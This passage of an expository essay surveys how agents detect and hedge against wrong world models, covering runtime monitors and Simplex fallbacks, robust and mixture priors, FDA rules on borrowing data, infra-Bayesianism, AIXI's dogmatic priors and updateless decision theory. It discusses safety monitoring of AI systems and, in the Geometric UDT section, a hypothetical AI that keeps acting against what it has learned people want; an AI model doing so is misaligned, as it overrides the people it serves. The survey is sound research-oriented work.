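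On a simulated four-lane road, the single-camera method scored highest under every type of noise shown. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried it on Cosmos, a large video-prediction model from Nvidia. When the input was corrupted, the method raised a measure of video quality from 0.755 to 0.810.

These experiments suited the method because the researchers corrupted the sensors but left the world as the model had learned it, and in the tests with several sensors at least one always worked. A flooded road or an unfamiliar vehicle could also produce a large error, and an agent that then ignored its camera would discard the evidence that its model was wrong. Its internal predictions would drift further from reality the longer it relied on them.

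Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, draw the opposite conclusion from surprise, and their controller responds to it by updating its model. In one simulation they changed how the system moved, and in another they made its sensor readings drift. Surprise rose in both, and the controller recovered each time by adjusting its model. A rise in surprise alone therefore doesn't show whether the system or its sensors have changed.

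*Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (2026) covers another cause of unexpected movement. A trained network's weights don't record whether a command means "go to this position" or "move by this amount". If the robot's controller uses a different convention from the one used in training, the robot will move unexpectedly even though its sensors and world model are sound.

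An agent can gather evidence to tell these causes apart. If it stands still, a slippery floor should stop causing surprises, but a broken camera will keep causing them. A second sensor also helps. Suppose a camera, a laser scanner and the world model each fail independently on 1% of trips, and every failure produces a disagreement. If both sensors disagree with the model, a failed model is then about 100 times as probable as two failed sensors with a sound model. But fog can blind both sensors at once, and Zollicoffer and colleagues chose not to rely on duplicate sensors because the same noise would affect them all.

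### After the alarm

Some responses make sense whatever the cause, such as widening safety margins in proportion to surprise, as Nuchkrua and Boonto's controller does. A stronger response is to hand control to a fallback, which engineers call runtime assurance. In the widely used Simplex design, a capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, with a simpler, trusted controller in reserve. A separate module checks whether the reserve could still keep the system safe if it took over later, and switches to it immediately if waiting would be unsafe. This check also depends on a model of how the system moves, so designers need to make that model cautious.

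*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, defines intervention latency as the time between an alert and a fallback, stop or human takeover taking effect. This latency adds to the detection delay. For example, a robot might travel at 1.5 metres per second, check ten predictions per second and need half a second to engage its fallback. It would travel about 4 metres before the fallback took effect if the detection delay were 21 predictions, and about 25 metres if the delay were 163. The survey recommends testing such systems with late alerts, disabled monitors and unavailable backup controllers.

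*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) studied warning signals inside OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. According to the paper, fallbacks such as repeating an action or aborting, which may prevent harm, neither identify what is wrong with the scene nor complete the task. A score that ranks failed runs above successful ones also isn't enough for deployment, according to the paper, because designers need to know the rates of false alarms and misses and how much usable warning time remains.

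*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, bases a safety guarantee on an explicit world model. Their design combines a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within that world model. If the world model is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real world. The AI's developers need to monitor the world model while the system runs and switch to a safe fallback if observations contradict it. An explicit model makes monitoring easier because it gives forecasts that a monitor can test, such as the ranges Kurečka and colleagues use.

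Monitoring is least useful for rare disasters. Suppose the world model puts the chance of an accident at one in a million per use, when the true chance is one in a thousand. A monitor that counts only accidents, and bets on the true figure, gathers no evidence against the model until the first accident. That accident multiplies the monitor's score by 1,000, which is usually enough to set off the alarm. To get a warning before anyone is hurt, designers have to test predictions that fail more often and less harmfully, such as those about braking distance.

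## How can a designer hedge before knowing whether the model is right?

Monitoring catches a bad model only after its predictions start to fail. A designer can also build doubt about the model into the agent before it starts work, but has to decide how much. If the model turns out to be right, this doubt usually makes the agent perform somewhat worse.

### Replacing one prior with a set

A designer might expect a robot to succeed 90% of the time and give that estimate the weight of 20 attempts, but could hardly justify those exact numbers over slightly different ones. In robust Bayesian statistics, the designer instead updates a set of priors on the same data and checks how much the answers differ. If all the priors lead to the same decision, the designer doesn't need to know which one was best.

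A common choice is the ε-contamination class, which contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × built-in prior + ε × q

where q can be any distribution at all. Peter Huber used this form in 1964 to describe data that includes a few bad measurements, and James Berger and others applied it to priors in the 1980s.

Suppose the robot is worth using only if its true success rate is at least 80%, and ε is 10%. After 20 attempts, the lowest posterior probability that the robot is good enough comes from putting all of q on the rate below 80% that best fits the data. That probability is

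(1 − ε) × m × P / ((1 − ε) × m + ε × L)

Here m is the probability that the built-in prior gave to the data, P is the answer from the built-in prior alone, and L is the probability of the data at that best-fitting rate. With 14 successes, m is 0.027, P is 0.53 and L is 0.19, so the lowest answer is 0.30. The highest answer comes from putting all of q on whichever rate at or above 80% fits the data best.

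| Successes in 20 attempts | Built-in prior alone | Range over the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 97% | 90% to 97% |
| 14 | 53% | 30% to 68% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.5% to 21% |

If the designer will use the robot whenever it is more likely than not to be good enough, the choice of prior matters only in the middle row. That row's range is probably too wide, because no one would have held the extreme priors before seeing the data. Berger and others narrowed such ranges by restricting q, for example to distributions with a single peak at the same point as the built-in prior's.

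### A prior that discounts itself

An agent that has to act needs one answer rather than a range. A mixture prior provides one by assigning probability w to the built-in model and 1 − w to a vague alternative. If the alternative treats all success rates as equally likely, the mixture belongs to the set above.

Data that conflicts with the built-in model shifts weight to the alternative. If the built-in prior gave the data probability m and the alternative gave it v, Bayes' rule changes the built-in model's weight to

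w × m / (w × m + (1 − w) × v)

Suppose w is 90% and the robot succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts. The built-in prior gave that result a probability of 0.13%. The alternative gave it 4.8%, or one in 21, because it assigns equal probability to every number of successes from 0 to 20. The odds therefore go from nine to one in favour of the built-in model to about four to one against it.

| Successes in 20 attempts | Weight left on the built-in model | Estimate from the built-in prior alone | Estimate from the mixture |
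|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (90%) | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| 14 (70%) | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| 10 (50%) | 20% | 70% | 54% |
| 6 (30%) | 0.4% | 60% | 32% |

With the built-in prior alone, the estimate always lands halfway between 90% and the observed rate, even when that midpoint is absurd. A normal prior on friction has the same fault, because the weight on the built-in value depends on the number of measurements and not on how far they are from it. Such a prior has thin tails, meaning that its probability drops very fast away from the centre. The likelihood of normally distributed measurements drops in the same way, so combining the two always gives an average. The mixture has a thick tail, which comes from the alternative, so it can put little weight on the built-in value when the measurements are far from it.

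The hedge does little harm here if the built-in model is right, but the designer's choice of w still matters. Raising w from 90% to 99% would leave the built-in model with 74% of the weight after 10 successes instead of 20%.

Making the alternative vaguer can make the agent slower to abandon its built-in model. If an alternative for friction covers a range ten times as wide, it gives any particular result about a tenth of the probability. The agent then needs evidence about ten times as strong to abandon the built-in value.

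### Counting data at less than full value

Built-in models often come from old data, such as simulated runs or trials at another site. A power prior discounts this data by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, chosen before the new data arrives. With an exponent of 0.1, 180 successes in 200 simulated runs count as 18 in 20, which gives the built-in prior used above. Unlike a mixture's discount, this one does not depend on the new data.

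Neither method helps if the model can't represent the truth. Both parts of the robot's mixture assume a fixed success rate and independent attempts. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, therefore discount the new data as well. They imagine ideal data that follows the model exactly and treat the real data as a slightly corrupted copy. Instead of conditioning on the real data, the agent conditions on the ideal data being within some KL divergence of it. The agent doesn't know how large the divergence is, so it gives it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The resulting "coarsened" posterior is close to an ordinary one with the likelihood raised to the power

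1 / (1 + n/α)

where n is the number of observations. This is tempering, but with an exponent that shrinks as data accumulates. The n observations count as nα/(n + α), which never exceeds α.

In Miller and Dunson's example, experimenters want to know whether a coin is fair, but recording errors might shift the share of heads by about 0.02. That shift corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2 × 0.02², so Miller and Dunson set α to its reciprocal, 1,250. Suppose the experimenters gave even starting odds to a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, and 51% of 100,000 tosses are recorded as heads. The ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is then about one in two million, while the coarsened probability is 96%. If 56% are recorded as heads, which is more than the recording errors could explain, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4%.

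Miller and Dunson's method also stops a model from growing more complicated to make up for small errors in its assumptions. They drew data from two lopsided groups and fitted it with a model that allows only symmetrical ones. As the data grew, the ordinary posterior kept adding groups to imitate the lopsided shapes, while the coarsened posterior settled on two.

If the recording was perfect after all, capping the data makes the experimenters' estimate of the coin's bias less precise. Its standard error can't fall below about 1.4 percentage points, whereas 100,000 good tosses would have brought it down to 0.16 without the cap. The cap also changes the trust horizon, counted in observations. If α is 1,250, the data never count for more than 1,250 observations, so a built-in prior with the weight of 2,000 observations always keeps its majority share.

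### Which exponent?

Miller and Dunson derive their exponent from an error the designer is willing to tolerate. Other methods estimate a fixed exponent from the data. Wu and Martin (2020) compared four of them in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. One was SafeBayes, which chooses the exponent that minimises prediction errors. Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker choose the exponent that makes an average observation change the agent's beliefs by the amount expected under a correct model. Simon Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted copies of the data. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin adjust the exponent until intervals that should contain the best value 95% of the time do so in resampled data.

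The friction example shows how far apart the answers can be. The built-in value is still 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the real value 0.50. But suppose the model assumes that each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2, when it is really 0.4. Applying the four rules to this case, with averages in place of a particular sample and plenty of data, gives these exponents:

| What the method aims for | Exponent | Measurements needed to match the built-in value's weight |
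|---|---|---|
| Small prediction errors (SafeBayes) | 1 | 16 |
| The expected change in beliefs | 0.55 | 29 |
| The right spread | 0.25 | 64 |
| Intervals that are right as often as stated | 0.25 | 64 |

An exponent of 0.25 corrects the error in the assumed noise, since the real variance is four times the assumed one. But it also keeps a wrong built-in value influential for four times as long. For the most accurate estimate, the built-in value should count as 0.4²/0.1², or 16 measurements, which an exponent of 1 happens to give. The choice of exponent therefore depends on whether the designer cares more about the estimate or its error bars.

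In simulations, Wu and Martin found that all four methods sometimes worked well, but that in other cases the model was too wrong for any of them to fix. Syring and Martin's method was designed to produce intervals that are right as often as stated, and it was generally the best at this. Martin is an author of both papers.

### How drug trials discount old data

Drug companies have to defend such choices to a regulator. If a company testing a drug in children already has results from adults, using them could let it enroll fewer children. Statisticians call this borrowing. For example, the final trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection approved in 2022, formally incorporated data from an earlier trial of the same product.

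The US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) explains why borrowed data usually needs a discount. If a company used adult results at full weight in a trial on children, those results would often meet the standard for success by themselves, and nothing observed in the children could change the conclusion.

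The FDA distinguishes static discounts, such as power priors, from dynamic ones, such as mixture priors, which borrow less from old results when new results disagree with them. Dynamic methods often have lower error, but the company has to specify more, including how to measure disagreement and how quickly borrowing should decline as disagreement grows.

Companies report a prior's weight as an effective sample size, measured in patients. With a dynamic prior, this number depends on the results. In the robot example, if the robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, the mixture prior pulls the estimate towards 90% about as strongly as 13.5 attempts would. If it succeeds in only 10, the prior pulls about as strongly as two attempts would. The FDA therefore asks companies to calculate the effective sample size across the range of plausible outcomes, and to recalculate it once the trial is over.

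The draft also asks companies to:

- fix the prior in advance, along with the rules for selecting old studies, so that they can't pick only the favourable ones;
- simulate what happens if the old data is misleading, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new patients;
- repeat the analysis with more and less borrowing; and
- discuss the prior with the FDA early, since agreeing on it takes time.

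A trial might count as a success if the posterior probability of a worthwhile benefit exceeds a stated level. In an ordinary trial, companies usually limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%. The FDA may agree to drop this limit for a trial that borrows outside evidence, because the limit assumes the drug does nothing, which contradicts a prior based on real evidence of benefit. The accuracy of the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior.

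The FDA allows Bayesian methods, but Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, takes the main message to be that companies must justify their designs. The FDA sets no maximum for how much a trial can borrow from old data. It says a reasonable amount depends on the situation and on how relevant the old data is, so it regulates how companies choose the amount and leaves the amount itself to negotiation.

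### Preparing for the worst case

The methods so far that give a single answer all need a probability or a discount. A designer who has no basis for either can keep the whole set of models and choose the action whose worst expected result across those models is best, a rule called maximin.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give an example with two slot-machine arms. One pays out with a probability between 30% and 70%, the other with a probability between 40% and 80%, and an unknown process can change both probabilities before every pull. A maximin agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even after the first arm has paid more for a long time, because an adversary could be making that arm look attractive. In this problem, the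 agent never overrides its starting assumption, however many observations it makes.

Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent treating all the allowed probabilities as equally likely would also choose the second arm. The two approaches differ when the designer's probabilities are badly wrong.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses can't include the real world, because the agents are part of it. Diffractor explains in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that such an agent can still learn simple properties of the world, such as that every second digit in a stream of data is zero, even if the other digits are unpredictable. A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism can therefore be the set of all worlds with some property, and the agent plans for the worst of them.

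A plain set of probability distributions isn't enough, because updating each one separately can make an agent abandon a good plan. Diffractor illustrates this with a fair coin. The agent sees the result, says "heads" or "tails" and receives a reward. It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them:

- In Copy, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

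Before the toss, the agent can see that it should say "tails" if the coin lands tails. The table shows what it can then expect from each answer if the coin lands heads.

| What the agent counts | Says "heads" | Says "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reward after heads | 1 in Copy, 0 in Reverse Heads; worst case 0 | 0 in Copy, 1 in Reverse Heads; worst case 0 |
| The average over both results of the toss | 1 in Copy, 0.25 in Reverse Heads; worst case 0.25 | 0.5 in Copy, 0.75 in Reverse Heads; worst case 0.5 |

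Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" either way, which guarantees an average of 0.5. An agent that sees heads and forgets the other branch no longer has a reason to follow that plan.

Infra-Bayesianism solves this by storing what the agent would have earned in the branches that didn't happen. Each member of the set, called an a-measure, consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It values a reward function f at

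λ × (average of f under μ) + b

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that satisfies certain conditions, and its value for f is the lowest value that any of its members gives. When the agent makes an observation, each member keeps only the part of μ that fits the observation and adds the expected reward from the excluded part to b. The agent then rescales the whole set. After heads, before rescaling, λ is 0.5 in both environments, and b is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. These values reproduce the second row of the table, so the agent sticks to its plan. If the set has only one member, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

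Agents can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty by averaging where they have probabilities and assuming the worst case where they don't. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction, mostly uses credal sets, which are simpler because they are closed, convex sets of ordinary probability distributions. The guarantees still require the real world to belong to one of the agent's sets. This is a much weaker requirement than an exact description of the world, but a designer can still fail to meet it.

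### The price of preparing for the worst

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on a problem with a trap. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent must learn which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but prepares for the worst about whether the world is risky. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows everything about the world.

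| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |

These Bayesian agents always take the action that looks best. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret is 99 times the 0.4 difference between the arms' average payouts, so in a typical run it pulled the worse arm almost every time to avoid a trap that wasn't there.

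Going by these medians, the hedge is worthwhile if the chance of being in the mostly risky setting is above about 6%. But a designer who could estimate that chance could include it in a Bayesian agent's prior. Maximin makes most sense for designers who can't estimate the chance, and they can't calculate whether the hedge is worthwhile.

The agent also handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, and its choices don't affect what situation it faces next. Aryal and colleagues leave decisions with several steps, continuous states and neural networks to future work. Their theoretical bounds on regret still grow in proportion to time.

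### Who decides how wide the set is

A maximin agent's choice can depend entirely on one edge of the set. If the designer of the two-armed problem had set the second arm's lowest probability at 20% instead of 40%, the agent would always have pulled the first arm, with its guaranteed 30%. So widening the set to be safe can reverse a decision as well as make it more cautious.

Records from several settings give the designer a firmer basis for choosing the width. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the set of distributions from several training sets, each collected under somewhat different conditions. The designer can also use records to set the weight w in a mixture prior. If the built-in success rate was about right at 45 of 50 earlier sites, w can be set to that measured frequency, 90%. Engineers who train a robot in many randomly altered simulators face the same choice when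 they decide how much to vary friction or mass.

Records support these numbers only if the next setting resembles the earlier ones. Someone has to judge whether it does, and in a drug trial the company must give the regulator its reasons in writing.

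## Can an agent keep its starting model for ever, and is that ever right?

The maximin agent in the last section never switched arms because its designer had designed it to prepare for an adversary. An ordinary Bayesian agent can also keep its starting model for ever, even if nobody intended it to. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should sometimes do this on purpose.

### A prior that no evidence can change

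The clearest case of an agent keeping its starting model for ever by accident involves AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could describe, and its prior favours those with shorter programs. It updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, giving less weight to distant rewards. No real computer could run AIXI. Its prior rules out none of these environments, but that does not guarantee that it will recover from a bad start.

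How short a program is depends on the programming language. For an agent that only predicts, a change of language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used what they call a dogmatic prior to show that no such limit holds for an agent that also acts.

Take any policy π that a program can carry out, such as "stay in the charging dock" for a cleaning robot. Leike and Hutter add a special world to AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses. As long as the agent follows π, this world behaves exactly as the usual mixture predicts. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward drops to zero for ever. The dogmatic prior gives this "hell" world a weight of ½ and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio matters.)

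While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior give the same probability, P, to everything it sees. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the hell world is then

½P / (½P + (ε/2)P) = 1/(1 + ε)

P cancels out, so the weight is the same after a million observations as after none. With ε = 0.01, the agent stays 99% sure that leaving the dock would be a catastrophe.

Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1. Leaving the dock earns nothing in the hell world and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. Suppose the robot earns 0.2 per step in the dock and could earn 0.8 by cleaning. The robot expects cleaning to earn about 0.008, so it will leave only if it expects to earn less than that in the dock.

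The monitors described earlier would not detect this error, because the hell world's forecasts are as good as the usual mixture's. AIXI doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes, although Leike and Hutter note that it does learn the true value of its own policy.

A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any slot-machine arm that sometimes pays, and can make it predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. AIXI gets stuck because it believes that a mistake would be permanent. If it cares only about the next reward, it predicts well, because the threat of future punishment no longer matters. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if it can always get back to any situation in every world it considers possible, provided that it looks further and further ahead.

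Leike and Hutter call the languages behind such priors unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One suggestion is to accept a language only if a short program can translate a standard language into it. But with ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary one, so it would pass. Someone would also still have to choose the standard language.

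### Exploration as a repair, and its danger

The agent gets stuck because it never tries anything else, so the obvious remedy is to make it explore. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws a whole environment from its posterior. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover nearly all of its discounted future reward, and then draws again.

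Leike and colleagues proved that if this agent has countably many hypotheses and one of them is the true environment, the expected gap between its future reward and the best achievable shrinks to zero. The agent may keep making mistakes for ever, but they become increasingly rare.

With the robot's dogmatic prior, about one draw in 101 comes from the usual mixture. If that draw leads the robot to clean and cleaning earns any reward, the hell world's probability falls to zero at once. Suppose the robot discounts reward by 1% per step and follows each plan until only 1% of the future value remains, which takes 459 steps. Even if every draw from the usual mixture leads to cleaning, the robot will stay in the dock for about 46,000 steps on average before trying it.

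The theorem gives no such figure for the general case, because its assumptions are too weak to imply any rate of learning. Exploration can also lose far more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe slot machines where one known arm always pays slightly less than 1 and a single unknown arm pays exactly 1. If the known arm pays 0.999 and there are 100 other arms, a Bayesian agent that sticks with the known arm loses 0.1 over 100 pulls. An agent using Thompson sampling loses about 50, because it tries one arm after another to find the best.

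The worst danger is a mistake that the agent can't undo. If the dock stands at the top of a staircase, a robot that samples a world model without stairs will roll off the edge. Leike and colleagues warn that their optimality result gives an agent no reason to avoid such traps. Once it is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so any of them counts as optimal. To meet this standard, an agent even has to explore every trap, in case it contains something valuable.

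Leike and colleagues could guarantee that the average reward lost per step also falls to zero only by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible until some time and perfectly afterwards, while another behaves perfectly throughout. The assumption requires the difference between the rewards they can expect from that time on to shrink towards zero as the time gets later. A robot in a simulator that engineers can restart meets this condition, unlike a robot on a staircase. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) concludes that there is no clear way in general to balance exploration against using what the agent already knows.

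### When an agent's choices confirm its error

Economists had met the same problem in game theory. In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. The beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. If a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is closed and always takes the tunnel, every trip goes as expected, even though one drive to the bridge would correct the mistake.

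An agent can still have this problem when the truth is among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. It proves that if the hypotheses of such agents include the true universe, the agents come close to an equilibrium in which each one's policy is best according to its own beliefs. The proof doesn't guarantee that those policies are in fact best.

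Exploration is a weaker remedy if the truth is not among the hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combined game theory with Berk's result that beliefs settle on the hypotheses nearest the truth in KL divergence. In their equilibrium, the agent takes the best action given its belief, and its belief is the nearest available to the truth, judged on the data that action produces. A different action produces different data, so a different wrong hypothesis may be nearest. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

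One example is an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the instructor's words have no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of praise or criticism, plus noise. The instructor tends to criticise bad performances and praise good ones. Because the next performance is usually closer to average, it is usually better after criticism and worse after praise.

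Suppose the instructor also faces a penalty for insincerity equal to twice the performance's distance from average. The nearest belief and the best action are then consistent when the instructor thinks that praise lowers the next performance by 1.43 standard deviations and criticism raises it by 0.33. The instructor criticises every performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is about 81% of them. An instructor who knew that praise and criticism had no effect would criticise only below-average performances.

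A little exploration would barely help. If the instructor tossed a coin to decide whether to praise or criticise every tenth student, and pooled all the results, the instructor would still criticise about 76% of the other students. Tossing a coin for every student would remove the illusion, because praise and criticism would then follow equally good performances on average. The better solution is a model that allows for regression to the mean.

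### Keeping the prior on purpose

An agent that uses Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) judges its options by its prior, even when it can see that the evidence contradicts that prior. The standard argument for this is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails.

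If p is the prior probability of heads, a policy of paying is worth

p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100

With a fair coin, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Before the toss, anyone would want to be the kind of person who pays. But an agent that updates on seeing tails lowers its probability of heads to zero, so it sees paying as a $100 loss and refuses. Omega predicts this, so the agent would have got nothing on heads either. An updateless agent keeps its probability of heads at 50% even after seeing tails, so it pays.

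The policy breaks even when p is 100/10,100, or about 1%. If the prior fixes the probability of heads at 0.5%, paying has an expected value of −$49.50 and the agent refuses, even if the coin was fair. The choice of prior therefore permanently determines whether the agent pays.

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, because its policy can include rules such as "if it rains, take an umbrella". If the result in each situation depends only on what the agent does there, the best overall policy consists of the best action in each situation considered separately, so the updateless agent behaves just like one that updates. The two differ only when the result in one situation depends on what the agent would have done in another. For a similar reason, infra-Bayesian agents keep track of rewards from branches that didn't happen.

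Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, asks what happens if Omega returns every week and makes the same offer about the same toss. The calculation doesn't change, so the updateless agent pays $100 every week for ever, for the sake of a world it has known since the first week isn't real. Demski suggests replacing the coin with a digit of π, which could never have been different. Many people who would pay once begin to doubt the policy at this point.

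### Bound by its earliest mistakes

Critics object that an agent has to fix its prior when it knows least and is then permanently bound by any mistakes in it. Demski illustrates this with Lizard World, an imaginary place whose inhabitants reward agents for refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. If an agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1% and the reward there is worth $1 million, refusing is worth $10,000 and paying only about $4,900, so the agent refuses. However many years it spends on Earth, it keeps refusing because it still acts on the original 1%. Unlike the agent with the dogmatic prior, which had no evidence against its imagined hell, this agent has overwhelming evidence that it isn't in Lizard World.

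An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many possible worlds, and a broad prior will contain many such oddities. Demski therefore argues that UDT "solves" counterfactual mugging only if someone has already supplied a prior that describes the situation correctly.

Competition can make agents fix their priors even earlier. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The driver who visibly commits to going straight wins, unless the other has done the same. Both therefore have a reason to commit before thinking it through, a problem known as a commitment race.

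The objection matters most for an AI that has to find out what people want. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) describes an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and that will learn which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. People may care only about the world they live in, which is the ordinary case, or they may care just as much about what the AI would have done if the answer had been different.

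| Policy | Prior expected value if people care about one world | If they care about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

In the second case, an updateless AI makes rainbows even when it knows that humans want puppies. A commenter replied that this is the right answer, since rainbows take fewer resources to make and, on these assumptions, it doesn't matter which world they are in. Demski agrees if the 50% means that people want a bit of each. But if it means that the AI is unsure whether humans want puppies or rainbows, the AI has an even chance of causing a disaster it could easily have avoided.

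### Updating some things and not others

Defenders of updatelessness reply that the agent can use any information that is worth using according to its prior, so it has no reason to avoid learning. That helps only if the prior is a good guide to what is worth using. Most other replies allow some updating.

In Demski's policy selection, the agent thinks for a limited time and then chooses a rule for how its later beliefs should guide its actions. This avoids the crudest early mistakes, but someone has to decide how long that initial thinking should last.

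Demski's 2024 essay also considers a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent always follows UDT, but with the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. Suppose the delay is a year. If Omega returns each week with the same toss, the agent pays for 52 weeks, $5,200 in total, and then stops. It still pays when Omega offers a new toss. The delay is a trust horizon measured in time since the agent saw the evidence, and nothing in the argument determines its length. Demski doesn't firmly endorse the condition, and presents the objection that an agent that updates at all has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either.

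*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that an agent change its prior only when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. The agent then asks what prior it should have started with if it had known of this possibility, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a driver who can predict her policy. She loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 if she swerves while the other driver goes straight, and loses nothing if only the other driver swerves. She assumes the driver will respond sensibly to her policy, so she commits to going straight. Then she sees the driver going straight too, and first considers that some drivers might never swerve. If she now thinks the prior probability of such a driver should have been c, going straight has an expected loss of 10c and swerving a loss of 1, so she should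 swerve if c is above 10%.

A closed-minded Alice would stick to her commitment as if reckless drivers didn't exist, and would crash whenever she met one. But an open-minded Alice can be manipulated. If she will swerve once she thinks of reckless drivers, a sensible driver can go straight just to put the idea in her head, and she loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer following the best policy. The 10% follows from the payoffs, but they leave open how Alice should choose c.

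Demski's *Geometric UDT* treats the choice of policy as a bargain between hypotheses. Each hypothesis is guaranteed at least what it would get from an agent that updates. Among the policies that make every hypothesis better off, the agent chooses the one with the largest product of gains. In the case where people care about both worlds, updating gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Any policy that gives one of them more gives the other less, so the agent makes what humans turn out to value. This gives up five points of prior expected value compared with always making rainbows, but the agent never ignores what it has learned about people. Demski acknowledges that the method gains nothing over ordinary updating when two hypotheses have exactly opposed values, because no policy can benefit both.

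These proposals suggest that keeping a prior on purpose makes sense only when the result in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, and the designer trusts the prior's probabilities for both situations. Neither condition gives a robot a reason to keep using a wrong friction value.

### Goals that depend on the old model

An agent that is ready to replace its model can still have a problem if its goals are written in terms of that model. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. The paper's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms may no longer be clearly defined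 objects. The new model may predict better without specifying which states the agent should want.

De Blanc proposes translating the agent's goal from the old model to the new one. The agent maps each state in the new model to states in the old model, with a probability for each, and also maps old states to new ones. It chooses the pair of mappings that makes the models match each other as closely as possible, as measured by KL divergence, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent senses. The value of a new state is then the average value of the corresponding old states, weighted by their probabilities.

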